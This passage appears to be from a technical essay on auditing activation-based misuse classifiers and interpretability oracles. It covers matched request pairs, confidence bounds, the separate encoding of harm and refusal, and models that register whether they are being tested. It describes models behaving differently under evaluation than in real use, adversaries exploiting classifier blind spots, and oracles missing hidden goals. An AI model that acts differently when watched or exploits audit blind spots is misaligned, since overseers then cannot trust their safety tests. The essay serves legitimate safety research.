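4. Reword requests without changing their labels and measure how far the activations move. Set ε large enough to cover, say, 95 percent of these movements.
5. Count the pairs whose activations are within ε of each other, and record the classifier's decision on both members of every pair.
6. Search for more collapsed pairs, by generating inputs from the activations of harmful requests or by looking up their nearest neighbours among stored activations.

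A classifier might still separate a pair within ε, but only by reacting to a difference no larger than an ordinary rewording produces.

Good pairs take work to construct. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) needed pairs in which a model refuses one request for safety reasons and the other because it lacks the knowledge. A language model wrote both versions together, changing the reason for refusal but keeping the action, object, sentence type and topic. A further pass revised pairs that contained giveaway words such as "hack", "illegally" or "fictional". Without that pass, a probe could have told the two requests apart by detecting those words.

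### Pairs that a probe ranks correctly but can't separate

Distances within pairs are not enough, because a classifier uses the same threshold for every request. Suppose a probe gives a harmless question about passwords a score of 2 and a harmful one 3, while a harmless question about malware gets 5 and a harmful one 6. The probe ranks both pairs correctly, but its score depends more on the topic than on the harm, so a threshold low enough to catch the harmful password question also blocks the harmless malware question.

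Schwarz found this pattern in five open models. The main probe for each model used the difference between the average activations of 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones. Schwarz set its threshold to catch about 95 percent of a separate set of harmful requests, then tested it on 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, matched by topic. The harmful request scored higher in 83 to 93 percent of the pairs. But the probes that caught 94 to 100 percent of the harmful requests also blocked 69 to 99 percent of the harmless ones. On a standard set of 250 harmless requests, they blocked at most 1.2 percent, so that test alone would have made them seem safe to use.

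Other kinds of classifier, trained on the same broad data, made the opposite mistake of letting harmful requests through. They caught only 20 to 67 percent of the harmful requests in the pairs, though they blocked at most 21 percent of the harmless ones.

For three of the models, Schwarz also trained classifiers on some of the matched pairs and tested them on the rest. The average of the two error rates fell to between 4 and 11 percent. The activations therefore contained information that separated the pairs, which the original probes did not use. That information may not have been about harm, however, because a classifier that used only the words in the requests ranked the matched pairs almost as well after similar training. Some difference in wording must have remained, although Schwarz had reviewed every pair by hand.

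*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports an even larger failure on new data. A probe on Gemma-3-27B was 99.4 percent accurate on requests like those in its training set but detected none of the harmful requests in HarmBench, another safety benchmark.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose that an audit finds no collapsed pairs. If a fraction p of all such pairs collapses, the chance that n independent pairs include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1 percent and n = 3,000, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A larger p would make a clean result even less likely, so 3,000 clean pairs show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1 percent. In general, the limit is close to 3/n:

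| Pairs tested, none collapsed | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 70 | 4.2% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Schwarz's 70 pairs cover ten categories of request, with seven pairs in each, so even a perfect score in one category would not have ruled out a high failure rate there.

The pairs also have to be independent. If someone fills in 30 templates a hundred times each, and pairs from the same template tend to either all collapse or all stay distinct, the sample may provide little more information than 30 independent pairs. The limit would then be about 10 percent.

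Even a good sample supports a conclusion only about pairs drawn in the same way. It puts no limit on how often pairs collapse when an adversary chooses the inputs, because someone who finds one collapsed pair in a billion can use it every time. Deliberate attacks on classifiers that read activations exist.

### Which requests resemble a harmful one

Luo and colleagues searched for inputs whose activations in Llama-3-8B-Instruct match those of harmful requests. They collected about 128,000 requests of up to 60 tokens. Most were harmless instructions from a general collection, and far fewer came from three safety benchmarks. They recorded each attention layer's output just before the model writes the first token of its reply, and trained their generator to produce requests with similar activations.

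One harmful request was for an email persuading someone to share their social security number. All ten samples shown for layer 18 were requests for emails with some dishonest purpose. Another request was to encourage someone to gamble their life savings. Its samples were about persuading people to commit crimes, cheat or lie, and none mentioned gambling. At this tolerance, the activation seems to encode that the user wants to talk someone into something bad, but not what the bad thing is.

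After reading such samples, Luo and colleagues defined three labels: whether a request is harmful, what kind of harm it involves, and the method, such as writing an email. They computed the feature consistency rate for each label. Harmfulness was consistent in every layer. The rate for method was higher in earlier layers and fell in layers 26 to 31. The kind of harm had lower rates throughout, perhaps because many requests fit several categories and the language model that assigned the labels was inconsistent.

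Harmful requests were rare in the collection, so samples unrelated to the activation would seldom have been harmful. The consistency is therefore good evidence that these activations separate harmful requests from typical harmless ones. It is much weaker evidence that they separate harmful requests from harmless ones that closely resemble them. A natural example to test is a request for an email warning someone never to share their social security number, but a general collection contains few such requests, and a generator trained on it would rarely produce one.

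The activations could have encoded either that a request was harmful or that the model was about to refuse it. The model probably refuses most requests this blunt, so in this experiment the two descriptions fit nearly the same inputs.

### Harmfulness and refusal are in different places

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by including harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They compared the positions of the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some fixed formatting tokens.

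When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request were closer to those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt they were closer to those for accepted harmless requests. A classifier that uses activations from the later position would therefore tend to miss the harmful requests that the model is about to answer. Luo and colleagues took their activations from that position, so refusal may explain at least part of what they found.

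*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also considers the possibility that the later position still represents harmfulness and that the model has misjudged these requests. To test this, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless requests about whether the request could cause harm. Shifting the activations in the harmfulness direction they had found changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting them in the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The model can therefore be pushed towards refusing without changing its judgement of harm, which is hard to explain if the two directions represent the same thing.

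Harmfulness may not be a single distinction. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, studied 11 categories of risk in three models. They subtracted the component that all the categories share and tested what remained in each. The remainder still carried information about harm in some categories but not in others. Results from pairs about fraud may therefore not carry over to pairs about weapons, so an audit should report each category separately.

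A model can also represent harm correctly and comply anyway. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and Zheng (2026) greatly reduced harmful compliance by removing a small set of parameters, and found that producing harmful answers is separable from the ability to recognize harm. A clean audit therefore justifies trusting a classifier that reads the activation, but not the model's own behaviour.

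### Telling a test from real use

Developers judge a model's safety largely by testing it, so it matters whether the model behaves the same way in real use. A model can act differently in tests only if some internal state distinguishes tests from real use.

Suppose tests and real use are equally common, and let e be the lowest possible error for a classifier that uses everything the later layers receive to tell them apart. By the error formula, the rate of any behaviour, such as helping with a harmful request, can then differ between tests and real use by at most 1 − 2e. If e were 45 percent, the rates could differ by at most 10 percentage points.

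This guarantee is hard to obtain. A probe that errs 45 percent of the time doesn't establish it, because a better classifier might exist. Since different prompts almost never share a state, the best classifier would make no errors unless some prompts occur in both settings. Developers can make the settings overlap by replaying real conversations as tests, including the instructions and tools the model had at the time. Otherwise, they have to find out which differences the model represents prominently and whether it acts on them.

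Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for such a difference in six open models. They used 16 pairs of short prompts, in which the model was talking to a real user in one prompt and an AI evaluator in the other. They averaged the difference in activations across the pairs to get a direction, then used it to separate ordinary conversations from an honesty test. At the best layer of every model, an ordinary conversation scored higher than a test question more than 70 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. In one model, Nemotron, the last token showed almost no separation after the earliest layers, but an average over all tokens showed a separation that an audit of the last token alone would have missed.

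At least 93.9 percent of each model's replies contained no hint that the model might be in a test, and the probe's score barely predicted which replies did. Reading a model's replies is therefore a poor substitute for examining its activations. But the probe's success is hard to interpret too, because honesty tests also differ from conversations in topic and style.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates the format of a prompt from its purpose by including benchmark-style prompts that come from real use and casual prompts that are really tests. Ordinary probes labelled more than 94 percent of the benchmark-style prompts from real use as tests. Probes trained on data in which format and purpose varied independently learned to tell the purposes apart. The activations therefore contain both distinctions, and a probe trained on pairs in which format and purpose vary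 together can learn format instead of purpose.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) link the states to behaviour in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. Across 35 open models, adding a statement that the situation was real lowered average compliance with harmful requests from 18.0 to 12.2 percent, and telling the models that a grader would assess the answer lowered it to 13.2 percent. In Llama-3.1-8B, they also shifted activations at three layers along a direction that separates tests from real use, which changed the rate of harmful answers by 7.5 points. Random directions of the same size had no such effect. Pushing the model towards "real use" made it safer and pushing it towards "test" made it less safe, so the states influence safety, at least in this model, but in the opposite direction from what people usually fear.

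Predicting the behaviour of a particular model remains difficult. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests how well probes can predict, from the activations of a model built for this kind of research, when the model will emit a certain marker. The best probe had a median score of 0.661 across four benchmarks, where guessing would score 0.5. Directions taken from contrasting prompts, like the one Heidari and colleagues used, had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. One of them reached 0.931 on a single benchmark, so testing on that benchmark alone would have been badly misleading.

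### When the auditing tool can't read the distinction

If an auditing tool doesn't find a distinction, the distinction may be missing from the activation, or the tool may be unable to read it. *When activation oracles learn not to read* shows how an oracle can lose the ability to report the very information an auditor wants.

The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give clues about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained oracles on activations from these models and asked them to name the secret word. One might expect an oracle to do best on the model it was trained on, but it did worst:

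| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the exact word (%) | Named it or something close (%) |
|---|---|---|
| the original model, with no secret word | 94 | 99 |
| a model with a different secret word | 71 | 86 |
| a model with the same secret word | 35 | 51 |

A linear probe could still identify the word from the oracle's own internal states far more often than the one time in five expected by chance. When the researchers removed the effects of the oracle's training from layers 18 to 23, the probability it gave to the word rose again. They also built a model with two secret words, "leaf" and "moon". An oracle trained on one of these words tended to miss that word but find the other.

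The oracle may have learned to ignore the secret word because the word was present throughout its training activations without helping to answer the training questions. The experiment covered only one base model and five words, and the effect was much smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about the word. But an auditor who trains an oracle specifically for a suspect model could easily create this problem, since a hidden goal might also be present in every training activation.

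Auditors have a few ways to tell whether a distinction is absent from the activations or present but undetected. The distance between two activations doesn't depend on a trained oracle or probe, so a pair far outside ε is distinct even if an oracle reports no difference. A probe trained on labelled pairs may find a distinction that an oracle misses, as Schwarz's matched training did for simpler probes. Auditors can plant a known secret in a copy of the model and check that their tool reports it. They should also use an oracle trained on the original model.

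It also helps to ask narrower questions. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared ways of estimating how confident an oracle is about a secret word. Giving the oracle a list of candidates and scoring each one was more accurate than asking an open question, and the scores better separated right answers from wrong ones. This works only if the auditor can list the possible answers in advance.

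### Are there too many distinctions to check?

A common objection to this approach is that nobody can list every difference a model ought to register. Twenty yes-or-no properties of a request give more than a million combinations, and real requests have far more than twenty properties. Random sampling doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we count every change of wording as a separate difference, nearly all the differences will be unimportant, and a model could pass the audit while missing the few that matter. It is also harder to notice a concept a network lacks than to find what the network computes.

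A particular safeguard depends on only some distinctions, so an audit can test those even though, as the objection says, it can't show that a model has no blind spots. A misuse classifier that can't separate attacking a network from defending one will fail at its job, however many other distinctions the model registers. Schwarz needed only 70 pairs to show that probes with nearly perfect scores on broad data would block most legitimate requests on the same topics.

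Checking several named distinctions is also practical. Twenty distinctions with 3,000 pairs each require 60,000 pairs. If no pair collapses, the 0.1 percent limit holds with 95 percent confidence for each distinction separately. For all twenty limits to hold at once with that confidence, each must rise to about 0.2 percent, which is still low. Writing 60,000 good pairs would probably be harder than running the model on them.

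People may still treat a few clean results as evidence about everything else. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. Searching for matches without a fixed hypothesis reduces this risk somewhat. Luo and colleagues had not planned to test whether the model keeps track of the method and the kind of harm, but noticed both by reading samples. However, a blind spot involving a kind of request the generator never learned to write could escape both the list and the search.
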